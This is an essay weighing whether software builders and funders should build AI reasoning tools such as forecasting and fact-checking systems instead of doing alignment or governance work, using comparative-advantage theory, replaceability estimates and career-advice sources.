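# Should software builders and technology funders work on AI reasoning tools rather than AI alignment and policy?

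## The tools, the alternatives and the people in question

AI reasoning tools are software that uses AI models to help people find out what is true, forecast events or decide well. Some people who fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe want many more of these tools soon. They expect governments and AI companies to face hard decisions about the technology at short notice, and they think better information could prevent some of the worst mistakes.

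Two other kinds of work address the same danger. Alignment research is technical work to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. AI governance is work on the laws, standards, institutions and agreements that shape how companies develop AI and how people use it. All three kinds of work draw on a limited supply of people and money. Advocates of the tools say that software engineers, designers, product managers, founders and some funders should work on them because their skills count most there. Critics answer that alignment and governance need these people more, and that the argument about skills gives them a reason to avoid those fields.

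### What the tools do

Advocates also call the tools "epistemic tools" and the field "AI for epistemics", from the philosophical term for matters of knowledge. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Its *AI for AI for Epistemics* uses the field's name both for making AI systems' answers more truthful and for building products that improve users' thinking.

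A forecasting system takes a question with a checkable answer, such as whether a certain bill will pass by June, gathers news and background, and returns a probability. Anyone can score the forecast once June is over. Under the widely used Brier score, the penalty is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. An 80% forecast gets a penalty of 0.04 if the bill passes and 0.64 if it fails. *Request for proposals: AI for forecasting and sound reasoning*, from Open Philanthropy (a large funder since renamed Coefficient Giving), mainly sought "judgmental" forecasting, where large sets of structured data cannot settle the question alone. It also invited tools that explain the reasoning behind a forecast, since a minister can do little with a probability alone.

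Fact-checkers have no such clean score. The closest widely used equivalent is Community Notes on the social network X, where users write corrections to posts and a correction appears once readers from across the political spectrum rate it helpful. In 2025 bots began writing some of these notes, though human raters still decide which ones appear. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes a similar service for the whole web. One AI model would draft a note with its sources, a second would predict whether a broad range of readers would find it helpful, so that the note could appear before people had rated it, and a browser extension would display it. Forethought roughly estimated that each post would take 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model produces), which would cost between one and ten cents at late-2025 prices. That is too expensive for a single reader, but the cost per reader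 is tiny when a post has thousands of them. The main doubts are whether people would adopt such a service and whether they would trust the good versions and not the bad ones.

Elicit, a research assistant for academic literature, helps users find papers on a question and summarises what they report. Ought, the small AI lab that created it, said in its 2022 *AMA* (a public question-and-answer session) that the design was based on supervising the steps of the reasoning and not just the final answer. Ought's *AI Safety Needs Great Product Builders* (2022) lists the choices this forced on Elicit's designers. They had to weigh terse answers, which please users, against showing the working, which earns users' trust. They also had to decide whether to build features that made up for weaknesses in current models, since those features might become worthless when the next model came out.

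The definition excludes closely related software that helps parties negotiate, checks compliance with a treaty, or addresses a single hazard, for example by screening for dangerous pathogens or automating alignment research. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), the essay that advocates cite most readily, argues for reasoning tools and this other software together, so its call for many people to change jobs covers more than building reasoning tools such as fact-checkers.

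### What alignment researchers and governance staff do

Most empirical alignment researchers write code and run experiments on AI models. They devise a test for some unwanted behaviour, run it, alter the model or its training, and run the test again. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, advertised for a research engineer to write scripts that generate test questions, run experiments that feed into the company's safety policy and contribute to papers. It asked for significant experience in software, machine learning or research engineering, and some experience of empirical AI research. Theoretical researchers work on proofs and mathematical frameworks, and there are fewer posts for them. According to *AI safety technical research*, a guide from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, research leads in both branches choose the questions and usually have doctorates, while contributors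 carry out the work. Contributors on the empirical side must be very good programmers. 80,000 Hours says strong software engineers can apply for those posts at once, even without a background in machine learning, though that background would help.

Governance work involves more reading, writing and meetings. A policy researcher picks a question, such as which tests a company should have to run before releasing a model, and writes up the options for officials. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research* lists clear writing and making good decisions with limited information among the main requirements. Inside government, staff draft bills and rules, brief their superiors and negotiate with other agencies. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* stresses that this work takes knowledge of institutions and a talent for building trust. Most federal posts also require US citizenship.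 Some governance work is technical. When the United States restricted exports of AI chips in October 2022, it set a performance threshold, and within months the chipmaker Nvidia had a chip for Chinese customers that fell just below it. 80,000 Hours' *Technical governance* cites this as a reason governments need people who understand the hardware, and reports that even a bachelor's degree in computer science often carries weight in Washington.

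### Builders and funders

A product builder is someone whose main skill is making software that people use. Ought counted web developers, product managers, designers, founders, generalist engineers and the staff who keep servers running, but not finance, personnel or operations staff. It had work for most of them. Back-end engineers were to record how a program splits a hard question into smaller ones, front-end engineers were to display that breakdown so that a person could follow it, and product managers were to keep the product from drifting towards crowd-pleasing features. Ought regarded this as AI safety work in its own right, because it hoped that AI systems with visible reasoning would be safer. The argument considered here instead offers the tools as an alternative to alignment research.

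An ordinary web developer and an experienced founder both count as product builders, but the case for sending them to work on the tools differs. The developer can turn a specification into working software, but someone else has to decide what is worth building and persuade a ministry or a newsroom to use it. An experienced founder or senior manager has done that before, and has also raised money, hired people and abandoned products that nobody wanted. Zershaaneh Qureshi leans towards the founder in 80,000 Hours' *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* (September 2025). Few organisations in the field have jobs to offer, so a newcomer may need to start their own project, and Qureshi looks for entrepreneurial people with strong judgement about what to build.

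Founders, though, are useful nearly everywhere. The forum essay *AI safety undervalues founders* argues that the AI safety field drives away people who could start and expand organisations by giving status to researchers and writers instead. Its author runs an AI safety organisation and admits the conflict of interest. If the essay is right, alignment and governance also badly lack the people best equipped to build reasoning tools. Those fields can more easily spare the web developer, who has less of what the tools need beyond code.

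Funders here are the people and institutions that decide where money for such work goes, including foundations and investors in technology companies. Open Philanthropy's call, for example, offered $100,000 to $1 million for projects of six months to two years. The Future of Life Foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* paid "researchers and builders" $25,000 to $50,000 each for twelve weeks in 2025 and offered some of them help starting organisations afterwards. EA Funds, which makes grants within the effective altruism movement, argues that a first $25,000 often decides whether a pilot happens. Money can fund any of the three kinds of work, so a funder is specially suited to the tools only if it has staff who can judge a software product, contacts among founders, or rules about what it may finance that favour the tools.

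### The argument for the tools

The argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Better AI reasoning tools would reduce the risk from advanced AI.
2. The tools will come too late, or not be widely used, unless more people with skills in building products and winning users work on them.
3. Product builders have those skills, and some funders know how to back such people.
4. The same people and money would add less in alignment research or AI governance.
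5. Therefore these people should work on the tools, and these funders should pay for them.

The reasoning behind premise 1 is that nearly everyone with power would prefer to avoid a catastrophe, so one would most likely result from misjudgement. Lukas Finnveden, in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), calls such mistakes "unforced errors" and says he would more than halve his estimate of the chance of an AI takeover if people held well-calibrated beliefs about it. But good forecasts also help people with bad aims, and work on forecasting may make AI systems better at planning, an ability that safety researchers fear. 80,000 Hours replies with a guess that misunderstanding causes more harmful decisions than malice does. Forethought also worries that a mediocre tool that wins the public's trust early could be very hard to displace.

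Premise 2 depends on timing. Forethought holds that the quality of AI models used to be the main obstacle, but that a shortage of serious development effort now matters more, since existing models could run several useful tools that nobody has built. Companies will probably build the profitable tools anyway, such as those for financial forecasting. There is much less money in forecasts for public policy or tools for moral reasoning, and 80,000 Hours argues that a lead of even a few months could matter if the tools arrive before the dangerous systems do. Forethought also expects AI to do more and more of the development work, which would leave trust, computing power and ways of checking quality as the scarce resources. At the event described in Manifund's *AI for Epistemics Hackathon*, Andreas Stuhlmüller of Elicit already thought the main challenge was to tell whether a tool improves anyone's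 thinking or is merely fun to use. That requires careful evaluation, which is not part of most web developers' work.

Premise 4 is the one the critics attack. It doesn't separate how productive a person would be in each field from how much good a given amount of work does there. Suppose a designer would be half as productive in governance as on the tools, but an hour of competent governance work does three times as much good as an hour on the tools. The designer should still go into governance. Personal fit, which is how good someone is at a job compared with others who might take it, also differs from comparative advantage, which depends on what everyone else in the group could do instead.

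### The opposing charge

The critics' case also depends on three claims. The first is that one more person or dollar does more good in alignment or governance than in reasoning tools. The second is that product builders could do that more urgent work, with training if necessary, and that funders could pay for it. The third is that the argument from fit leads both groups to choose the tools instead. If all three are true, that argument leaves alignment and governance with fewer people and less money than they would otherwise have.

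80,000 Hours likes AI reasoning tools but also gives some support to the case for alignment and policy. It recommends working on the tools only "sometimes" and warns readers that they might do more good on one of its top-priority problems, although it allows that it may be underrating the field. In its guides, it invites software engineers into alignment and describes people with technical training as badly undersupplied in governance. Forethought, by contrast, wants far more people to move into work on the tools.

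The claim about diversion is easy to overlook and may be the weakest of the three. A web developer who leaves an advertising company to build a fact-checker takes nothing from alignment research unless the developer would otherwise have gone into alignment. The 2025 forum post *Expanding EA's AI builder community* shows how hard it is to judge motives. Its author, who now recruits builders full-time, had earlier quit a job in AI governance, citing unease about helping to impose permanent restrictions on a technology that people barely understood. That departure looks like the loss that critics fear, but a better argument about fit would hardly have changed the author's unease.

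### Which evidence bears on which claim

No one can test premise 1 directly because the catastrophe has not happened, so support for it has to come from argument and the judgement of people who have thought about it. The other premises are easier to test, though each kind of evidence is relevant to only some of them.

| Kind of evidence | What it bears on | What it cannot settle |
| --- | --- | --- |
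| Economic theory | Whether the conclusion follows from the premises, and what "add less" has to mean in premise 4 | The actual productivity of anyone, or the value of any field |
| Expert judgement | The value of the tools (premise 1) and the critics' claim that other work is more urgent | Whether experts who run or recruit for such projects are right |
| Hiring data | Whether builders could get and do jobs in alignment and governance (premise 4 and the critics' reply to it) | How much good those jobs do |
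| Records of finished projects | Whether the tools need builders' skills and builders can deliver (premises 2 and 3) | What would have happened without the project |
| Funders' decisions | Where money is short, and whether some funders are better placed to back tools (premises 2 to 4, for money) | Whether the funders chose well |
| Measurements of AI in software work | How long builders' skills will stay scarce (premises 2 and 3) | Whether faster coding yields tools that people trust |

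## Economic theory: when fit justifies a choice of work

The argument for sending product builders to AI reasoning tools relies on the economic idea of comparative advantage. A country can gain by importing wine even if it makes wine more efficiently than its trading partner, because its workers are more useful in another industry. Careers advisers have tried to apply this idea to people who want their work to do good. Applied carefully, it supports the argument about builders less than the term suggests, and it sometimes implies that a person should take the job they are worse at.

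### Two people and two jobs

The 2018 80,000 Hours article *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* illustrates the idea with two imaginary people, Carlie and Dave, who can each go into research or outreach. The table shows how much good each would do in each field, in arbitrary units.

| Person | Research | Outreach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Carlie | 2 | 7 |
| Dave | 1 | 4 |

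If both fields have room for everyone, Carlie and Dave should both do outreach, for a total of 11 units. Each can choose the field where they would produce more, without knowing anything about the other person.

Now suppose there is only enough useful work for one researcher and one outreach worker, so Carlie and Dave must take different jobs. If Carlie does outreach and Dave does research, they produce 7 + 1 = 8 units. If they swap, they produce 2 + 4 = 6. So Dave should do research, even though he would do four times as much good in outreach and is only half as good a researcher as Carlie. This is because moving from outreach to research reduces Carlie's output by 5 units but Dave's by only 3.

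80,000 Hours uses separate terms for considerations that favor different jobs in this example. Dave's "single-player advantage", the job in which he would do the most good if he ignored what anyone else could do, is outreach. His comparative advantage, the job in which he adds the most once he and Carlie coordinate, is research. Personal fit also wrongly favors outreach, because Dave is 57% as productive as Carlie in outreach but only 50% as productive in research.

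The answer also depends on how the two kinds of work combine. In an appendix, 80,000 Hours treats the numbers as amounts of talent, lowers Dave's outreach figure from 4 to 3, and tries several formulas for the total. One multiplies research by outreach, so that each is worthless without the other. Dave should still do the research, since 7 × 1 = 7 beats 2 × 3 = 6. If Dave's figure had stayed at 4, the second product would have been 8, and Carlie should have done the research. Another formula squares the total talent in each field before adding, so that each added unit of talent achieves more than the last. Then both should do outreach, which yields 100 units against 50 from the best split. Assigning the jobs therefore requires knowing how the work combines, as well as what each person can do. For reasoning tools, that includes knowing whether a forecasting system is much use without governance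 staff to act on its forecasts, and whether a field of isolated two-person projects achieves anything before it reaches a certain size.

### When other people's abilities matter

80,000 Hours gives three conditions under which comparative advantage is likely to part company with the simple rule of doing whatever one does best.

Fit can justify a choice of work when extra workers in a role become less valuable, or when the roles depend on each other. A research group that can afford three people will hire an economist, a biologist and a psychologist before it hires a second economist. To illustrate dependence between roles, 80,000 Hours imagines 30 Carlies and 30 Daves, who can do charitable work or earn money to fund it. Each Carlie can produce 3 units of good directly or donate $4, and each Dave can produce 1 unit or donate $2. Each direct worker costs $2. If all the Daves earn, their $60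 pays for all the Carlies, who produce 90 units. If 20 Carlies earn instead, their $80 pays for the other 10 Carlies and the 30 Daves, who together produce only 60. The Daves should therefore earn the money, even though each Carlie could donate twice as much.

This condition may make comparative advantage irrelevant to the choice to build reasoning tools. Their advocates describe a field with very few people, where a second or tenth good builder would be nearly as useful as the first. If so, the field is like outreach when it had room for everyone, and a builder only has to compare the good they would do on the tools with the good they would do elsewhere. 80,000 Hours suspects that comparative advantage matters more within small teams than in large groups, where one more person hardly changes the value of the next.

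Another condition is that other people respond to one's choice. If Dave will do outreach whatever happens, Carlie can join him and add nothing, or do research and add 2 units. She should do research, even though ideally she would do outreach and Dave would do research. In a market, prices coordinate these choices. If Portugal is better placed to make wine and Britain to make cloth, each profits by specialising. Preventing a catastrophe has no such price. People learn what a field lacks through conversation, surveys and hiring managers, and some ignore it. A builder who leaves alignment research because someone better suited will step in is assuming that such a person exists and will notice the need.

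The last condition is a mismatch between the skills a community has and the skills it needs. If half the jobs are in research and half in operations (the management and administration that keep an organisation running), and people's talents divide the same way, everyone can follow their own fit. If 70% of them fit research best, some of the surplus should do operations. In 2018, 80,000 Hours had the impression that software engineering, mathematics and philosophy were relatively common skills among effective altruists, while operations skills were in short supply. That impression was not based on a survey and is now eight years old. But where good engineers are plentiful, skill at software does not prove that a person has a special role, because others could do the same job.

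### Why "I am best at building products" is not enough

80,000 Hours argues that people deciding whether to take a well-paid job and donate should compare their earning power with that of others in the same community. It often meets people who consider only how much they could earn themselves. Some people doing charitable work directly could have donated more than $500,000 a year, so someone with slightly lower earning power might do more good by working directly and leaving the earning to those who could earn more.

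"I am best at building products, so I should build reasoning tools" has the same flaw. Establishing a comparative advantage in the Carlie and Dave case takes four numbers, which are what each of the two people would achieve in each of the two jobs. The builder's statement gives at most a ranking of two of them. Suppose Carlie is an experienced founder, Dave is a web developer, and the jobs are building reasoning tools instead of outreach and engineering on an alignment team instead of research. Each is better at building tools than at alignment engineering. If there is room for both, both should build tools. If only one of them can usefully lead a tool project and the alignment team needs someone, Dave should join the alignment team, even though he is best at building products.

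West (2022), in *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you're best at*, describes how people make this mistake and says that, in his experience, the theory misleads people more often than it helps them. Ben West was recruiting for the Centre for Effective Altruism. Some candidates told him they were the world's best at optimising their employer's obscure database, so they should stay there and leave his vacancies to people with a comparative advantage in charity work. They had considered only their own skills, not what employers needed. West argued that a middling graphic designer at an organisation that badly needs one can do more good than a superb database engineer somewhere else. He added that outsiders can't see who else is applying, so they should apply and let the employer compare candidates. As a recruiter, he had an interest in getting more applications, but he is right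 that employers have the information needed to make that comparison.

Jay Bailey, a software engineer who thought himself better at engineering than at writing, replied to West. His applications for engineering jobs at effective altruist organisations had gone poorly, while his entries in writing contests had won small prizes. He wondered whether his comparative advantage lay outside engineering, because the community already had so many strong engineers. These results are thin evidence, but he learned something from them about other people's abilities that he could not have learned by reflecting on his own.

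West's objection applies to reasoning tools as much as to the alternatives. It rules out both "I am a builder, so I should build" and "I am an excellent programmer, so I should do alignment research". If reasoning tools badly need people who can get a ministry to try a forecasting system, an outstanding programmer might do more good as a mediocre salesperson than by programming.

### The case for putting fit before cause

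The April 2018 forum essay *Comparative advantage in the talent market* makes a more ambitious version of the argument from fit. It argues that effective altruists should take the job that suits them best compared with others in the movement, even when that job addresses a problem they don't consider the most important.

In the main example, Allison has a doctorate in machine learning and a background in policy, but thinks animal suffering is the most important problem. Bettina trained in economics and has worked as a farm-animal activist, but now thinks AI matters far more. If each works on the cause she thinks matters more, both do passable work. If they swap, Allison works on AI and Bettina on animal suffering, where their experience is more useful. The author concluded that their combined impact would then be much higher, however valuable the two causes really are.

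That is true only of a swap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Allison would produce 5 units of work on AI and 2 on farm animals, and Bettina the reverse. Swapping gives each cause 5 units where it would have had 2, so both women should be pleased. But both could also work on AI, which would give it 7 units and the animals none. If a unit of work on AI is worth more than two and a half times a unit of work for animals, that arrangement is better than the swap, and Bettina's better fit with animal work is no reason for her to do it. Allison would never agree to it, because she ranks animals above AI. The swap makes sense for the two of them because they disagree about which cause matters more.

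Product builders and alignment researchers mostly fear the same catastrophe but differ over how to prevent it. A commenter on *Comparative advantage in the talent market* objected that people with the same values have nothing to trade, and that each should work wherever they would achieve most, given how much one more person adds there. Another commenter worried that people who switched fields on their own, hoping others would switch in return, would only add to whatever was already popular. A builder who leaves alignment for reasoning tools completes a trade only if someone better suited to alignment takes their place.

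The author answered two other objections. The first was that people work badly on problems they don't rank first. The author replied that many effective altruists had changed causes at least once, so their motivation must be somewhat flexible, and that films of factory farms would probably make animal work more compelling. The author took the second objection, that "people don't do that", more seriously. Nobody wants to work on somebody else's favourite problem while everyone else sticks to their own, so the community may be stuck in an arrangement that no one can improve alone. The author proposed remedies including praising people who switch and finding a donor to compensate the cause they had left.

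One commenter was already working on biological risks for reasons of comparative advantage, despite believing that AI was the bigger danger. The commenter thought such moves were easier between problems that a person considers roughly comparable. Someone who believes that one cause is far more valuable than another will not switch for a better fit. Reasoning tools, alignment and governance are similar enough by this standard that a builder can move between them without giving up much of what they believe. This makes the argument from fit more plausible here than in Allison's case.

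How far fit can justify a choice of work depends on whether people's fit or the importance of the work varies more. In *We’re the 80,000 Hours Career Advising team*, a public question-and-answer session, Hoskin said that the spread in personal fit is "often larger than the spread between problems". But according to 80,000 Hours' *The world’s biggest problems*, choosing the right problem could multiply a person's impact more than a hundredfold, which would make it the most important factor. An adviser makes a similar point in 80,000 Hours' *Why many people underrate investigating the problem they work on* (2023).

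The two positions are compatible if Hoskin meant the spread among problems already on the short list, though she did not say so. 80,000 Hours' *Personal fit* describes fit as often the most important factor once a person has identified some promising paths. The forum post *Personal fit is different from the thing that you already like* advises people to look for high-impact options first and ask about fit afterwards. Tools, alignment and governance would all be on a short list of responses to AI risk. A hundredfold gap between them seems unlikely, but a fivefold gap seems plausible and could easily outweigh a difference in fit.

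The evidence that fit varies enormously also has limits. 80,000 Hours' *How to find the right career for you* cites a study of leaders in several fields, in which the top tenth made about half of all contributions and the most productive person was usually about 100 times as prolific as the least. But the study compares different people within a field, while a builder needs to compare how well the same person would do in two fields. Somebody who would be outstanding at building tools may well be outstanding on an alignment team. Some of the gap between people is also due to luck, and much of the rest is hard to predict. Employers' best selection tests have a correlation of only about 0.4 with job performance, so someone who scores one standard deviation above average should expect to perform only 0.4 standard deviations above it. Before they start, builders can act only on the part of their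 fit that they can predict, which is much smaller than the full variation.

### A test for a single builder

These pieces combine into a test for one builder choosing between building a reasoning tool and taking a job in alignment research. The test uses five quantities. All except c are measured in the same units of good done over the same period.

- T is the value of the tool if the builder makes it.
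- c is the share of that value that would not have come anyway, from another team or a commercial product.
- A is what the builder would achieve in the alignment post.
- R is what the replacement, the person who would otherwise fill that post, would achieve in it.
- D is what the replacement would achieve elsewhere if the builder took the post.

The builder's choice changes three things, and the test comes from adding them up.

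| | Builder makes the tool | Builder takes the alignment post |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value from the tool | T | (1 − c) × T |
| Value from the alignment post | R | A |
| Replacement's work elsewhere | 0 | D |

Making the tool is better if T + R is greater than (1 − c) × T + A + D. Subtracting (1 − c) × T and R from both sides leaves

c × T > A − R + D.

The left side is what the world gains because this builder made the tool instead of somebody else, and the right side is what it loses because the builder did not take the alignment post. The same test works for a governance post, and a builder who could get either post should use the one with the larger right side. Funders need a different test because this one depends on how well a person's skills match a job, and they contribute money.

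Two cases with made-up numbers show how this works. In the first, a founder could build a tool that nobody else will build, and an alignment team has plenty of strong applicants for the post the founder could fill. Let T = 6, c = 1, A = 4, R = 3.5 and D = 1. The left side is 6 and the right side is 4 − 3.5 + 1 = 1.5, so building the tool is much the better choice. If the founder builds it, alignment research loses half a unit at that post, plus the 1 unit that the applicant who fills it would have produced elsewhere.

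In the second case, companies will supply most of the tool's value anyway, and the alignment team has nobody else to hire. T is still 6 and A is still 4, but c = 0.25, R = 0 and D = 0. The left side is 1.5 and the right side is 4. Building the tool would leave the alignment post empty and move a scarce person to a product that would mostly have existed without them.

In both cases the builder is better at building tools than at alignment, by 6 to 4, yet the right decision differs. Neither change alone reverses the first result. If only a quarter of the tool's value is additional but the alignment team still has plenty of applicants, the two options are equal at 1.5. If the alignment team has no other applicant but all of the tool's value is additional, the tool is still the better choice, by 6 to 4. With these numbers, the critics' charge of diversion holds only if the alignment post is hard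 to fill and at least a third of the tool's value would have been produced without the builder.

### How replaceable is the builder?

Much of the test depends on R and D. R may be well below A even for a popular post, though people often assume that the post will go to someone just as good. 80,000 Hours used to encourage this assumption, but in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), its co-founder Benjamin Todd apologised for having presented the idea too simply, which may have put people off useful jobs. A surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations has probably saved fewer than 100 lives, since another surgeon would have done many of them, but nobody can assume that the true number is close to zero. An employer may fail to find anyone else at the same salary, the next candidate may be much worse, and a displaced candidate may go on to do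 something useful.

Having many applicants doesn't settle the matter either. 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) reports a simple simulation of hiring in which applicants had random ability. When ability followed a normal distribution, the bell curve that describes heights, the gap between the best and second-best applicants soon shrank to about 0.3 standard deviations as applicants were added. When ability followed a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of exceptional people, the gap grew with the number of applicants, so a post with 500 applicants could be harder to fill properly than one with 50. With a less extreme tail the gap stayed constant, and mistakes in judging applicants narrowed it. 80,000 Hours did not know which distribution describes real jobs.

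The gap also depends on how many people an employer is hiring. In the log-normal simulation, the difference between the tenth and eleventh applicants was a twentieth of the difference between the top two. A builder who would be the last of ten engineers to join an alignment team is therefore easy to replace, but one who would lead it may not be. Hiring data is needed to determine who would fill such posts.

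The builder can still do good by taking the alignment post even if a replacement would do the job equally well. If R equals A, the right side of the test shrinks to D, the good that the other person would do if the builder took the post. Todd made this point in a 2020 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs*. Either nobody else could do the job, and the builder's work there counts in full, or somebody could, and taking it frees that person for something else. That person may in turn displace a third, so D has to include the good done along the whole chain. D falls towards zero when a field has few good jobs and the people who don't get one find nothing useful to do, although even they could take an ordinary job and donate part of their pay.

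Todd described the two extremes. The UK, he said, has a fixed number of barristers and far more people who would like to be one, so each is highly replaceable. A fast-growing organisation may instead hire everyone who meets its standard, up to the number its managers can train. A new recruit there takes nobody's place, so R and D are both zero. For jobs in between, he guessed that allowing for the labour market would halve a person's apparent impact on average. He also thought that this correction was usually smaller than the uncertainty about whether the organisation was doing anything useful.

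Builders can find out some of this by asking hiring managers. 80,000 Hours suggests asking how much the candidate would achieve in the role, how much the other candidates would achieve, and what those others would do if they weren't hired. The answers are rough estimates of A, R and D. A manager can also say what annual donation the organisation would accept in place of the candidate, which puts a price on A. Hiring managers can't supply T or c, so a builder has to find out who else is working on similar products and guess what a finished tool would be worth.

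For tools, the test leaves out what the other team does instead. When another team would have built much the same product, c is low and the builder's time appears wasted. But if that team hears of the project early enough, it can build something else, just as a displaced job candidate can find other work, and anything useful it builds is part of what the builder has added. A builder who announces a project publicly and early may therefore waste less effort than the test implies.

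### What the test leaves out

The formula handles harm badly. If T were negative, say for a persuasive fact-checker that is often wrong, multiplying by c would make the tool look almost harmless whenever somebody else was likely to build something similar. 80,000 Hours rejects that reasoning for harmful jobs. A large harm is still large when halved, and most moral theories outside consequentialism forbid hurting people even if someone else would have hurt them anyway. In Todd's example, it is wrong to shoot a man even if a hitman would have shot him a moment later. Doing harm may also damage a person's character and reputation, or encourage others to do the same.

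The test also compares one period of work with another and leaves out what the builder learns. A founder whose first tool fails may be much better at building the next one. Shortages also change over the years. In the discussion of *Comparative advantage in the talent market*, a commenter imagined someone who is 50% better than a colleague at operations and 75% better at research, but who goes into operations because the movement is short of operations staff. Then someone even better at operations arrives, and by that time it is hard to move back to research. Another commenter recalled that the main shortage before operations had been in AI strategy researchers, and before that in web developers. An engineer who trained for years to meet one of these shortages might have finished after the shortage had moved to another role.

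Motivation matters because A and T both assume that the builder stays fully productive. The commenter who worked on biological risks had earlier worked in public health, and struggled to stay motivated despite finding it valuable in itself. A builder who joins an alignment team out of duty might start at 4 units and drop to 2 after a year. The same could happen to an alignment researcher who moves to a software start-up and finds that the work is mostly sales calls.

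Every term is uncertain, and some are close to guesses. Employers know their jobs well and want to choose the right people, yet 80,000 Hours cites a headhunting firm that made 20,000 placements and found that about 40% of the senior hires were gone within 18 months. T is probably harder to predict than any of the terms on the alignment side, because a few products succeed and most are hardly used. If a tool has a one-in-ten chance of being worth 60 units and is otherwise worthless, T is 6 on average, but nine in ten such builders will see no return. In the first worked case, the founder's 6 against 1.5 would become 3 against 3 if the tool were worth half as much as hoped and the loss to alignment were twice as large. The second case is more sensitive, because errors of the same size in the other direction would turn 1.5 against 4 into 3 against 2, and the builder who seemed to be needed in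 alignment should have built the tool.

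## Expert judgement: what builders and career advisers recommend

To choose between building a reasoning tool and taking an alignment job, a builder needs to estimate T, the value of the tool, and c, the share of that value that nobody else would have supplied. Nobody has measured either, so builders who want a rough idea have to ask people who make such tools or give career advice. Those people disagree about how many others should join the field. The earliest advocates didn't think builders had to choose, because they regarded their product as alignment research.

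### Product work as alignment research

Andy Jones had argued in a post that AI safety needed great engineers, and Ought's 2022 call for product builders sought to extend that claim to designers, product managers and others who make software. Technical safety work used to happen in universities and research labs, but by 2022 researchers had concrete proposals for safer AI. Somebody had to turn those proposals into working systems and test whether they worked in ordinary use.

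The clearest example was a job for infrastructure engineers. Elicit sent different tasks to many AI models, some in-house and some run by other companies, and had no way to record all of the traffic. Ought wanted a layer of software between Elicit and the models that would save each task with its result, switch to another model when one failed, and divide users' requests between models to compare them. Any software company might want such a layer, but the saved pairs of tasks and results had a further purpose, which came from an alignment proposal called iterated distillation and amplification.

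The proposal is to repeat two steps, amplification and distillation. Suppose a user asks whether a drug works, and a model's immediate answer is poor. In amplification, a program splits the question into smaller ones, such as which trials exist and how large they were, puts each to a model, and combines the answers. This is slow and expensive, but the result should be better, and a person can check each part. In distillation, engineers train a new model on many pairs of questions and combined answers until it can produce similar answers in one go. The new model answers the smaller questions in the next round, so the program can take on harder overall questions.

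Ought imagined collecting 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples of a resource-intensive step-by-step breakdown, then training a model to replace it. Elicit's users would supply realistic questions and could mark bad answers. If all went well, the models would become more capable and people could still check how the system reached its answers. The weak point is distillation, because a model trained to give the same answers as the breakdown may reach them in a different way.

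Designers and product managers had a less obvious role. Ought called interface design an alignment problem, and a more neglected one than other areas of safety research. Its designers had to choose, for instance, between familiar layouts and new ways of working that might be more valuable later. Its product managers had to learn what the models could do, because the team regularly proposed features that turned out to be impossible. The largest model the team had made up facts when asked to summarise several papers in one or two sentences, though splitting the task into steps helped.

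One reader replied that product managers and engineers are useful only if somebody has an approach to AI safety worth scaling up, and that otherwise a small group of researchers with some support staff would do about as well. The objection is serious because the case for counting Elicit as safety work depended on the idea that splitting questions makes AI safer. If that idea failed, Elicit would still help people read scientific papers, but a builder would need a different reason to think it reduced the risk from AI.

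Later advocates mostly argued instead that the tools could improve human decisions, whether or not anyone learned from their design how to align a model. This made the tools easier to justify without a theory of alignment, but it also meant that a builder who chose to work on them might be giving up alignment work.

### The skills a founding team needs

Benjamin Todd (2024) gave an early version of the newer argument in *The most interesting startup idea I've seen recently*, crediting the idea to the researcher Carl Shulman. Todd argued that someone who expects AI to advance quickly should build a product that improves as the models do. The product would then become better at helping with questions such as how likely a new system is to be misaligned.

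Todd suggested starting with ordinary customers, perhaps in finance, where a company could earn money and build a reputation. The company could then offer a free version of its tool to political leaders, so that they would already be using it for other questions when a big decision about AI came up. He thought such a project might begin inside a hedge fund or an AI company, or as a consultancy or a non-profit. The founders would have to balance independence, which makes users trust them, against access to the best models and to decision-makers in AI companies.

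His ideal founding team combines expertise in forecasting or decision-making, expertise in AI, product and entrepreneurial skills, and knowledge of the first group of users. Most product builders have one of the four. A founder who has already sold software to governments might have two. The skills probably depend on each other, since a good interface on a bad forecasting system mainly helps people believe bad forecasts. A designer could therefore contribute a lot alongside a strong forecaster but very little alone, so a builder can't estimate T without knowing who else will be on the team.

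Todd thought a founder who lacked one of these skills could probably learn it within a year, though he gave no evidence for that figure. If he is right, a builder can learn enough about forecasting to start a company, but a forecaster can also learn enough about products, so builders will not be scarce for long. A builder who can learn that much about AI in a year might also be able to prepare for a job on an alignment team.

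Todd called the post an invitation to explore the idea and said he had no fleshed-out proposal. He advised people with a promising angle to try it on a small scale, and others to first join a forecasting organisation or a company that makes AI applications. His list of existing projects had five entries, including Ought and Elicit. He also counted some interpretability research (the study of what goes on inside AI models) and some approaches to alignment, provided they helped people get the truth out of AI systems, so the line between tools and alignment was still blurred in 2024.

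### The case for 30% of the field

In a March 2025 Forethought essay, Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt asked people already working on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) to change what they were doing. They accept that the market will supply most valuable AI applications fairly soon after they become possible, so nobody should expect to bring one forward by decades. But companies leave gaps and need time to fill them. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest that extra effort might gain only weeks or months for the most obviously profitable applications, and many months or even years for those that fewer people would pay for or have thought of.

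Forethought describes four ways to gain that time. People can collect training data and write tests that developers will compete to pass. They can improve scaffolding, the software around an existing model. They can persuade whoever controls computing power to use it for useful applications. Or they can remove obstacles that have little to do with AI, by building a better interface, earning a reputation for reliability or preparing institutions to use the tool. Product builders have a clear advantage only in removing these obstacles, and perhaps in scaffolding.

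Work on scaffolding may not last, because the next general model often does better without it. Vaintrob accepted this in an interview for Forethought's podcast, but thought a temporary gain could still matter if it came at a critical time. She recalled a study by Epoch, a research institute that tracks AI progress, in which improvements around a model helped as much as using 5 to 30 times more computing power in its initial training.

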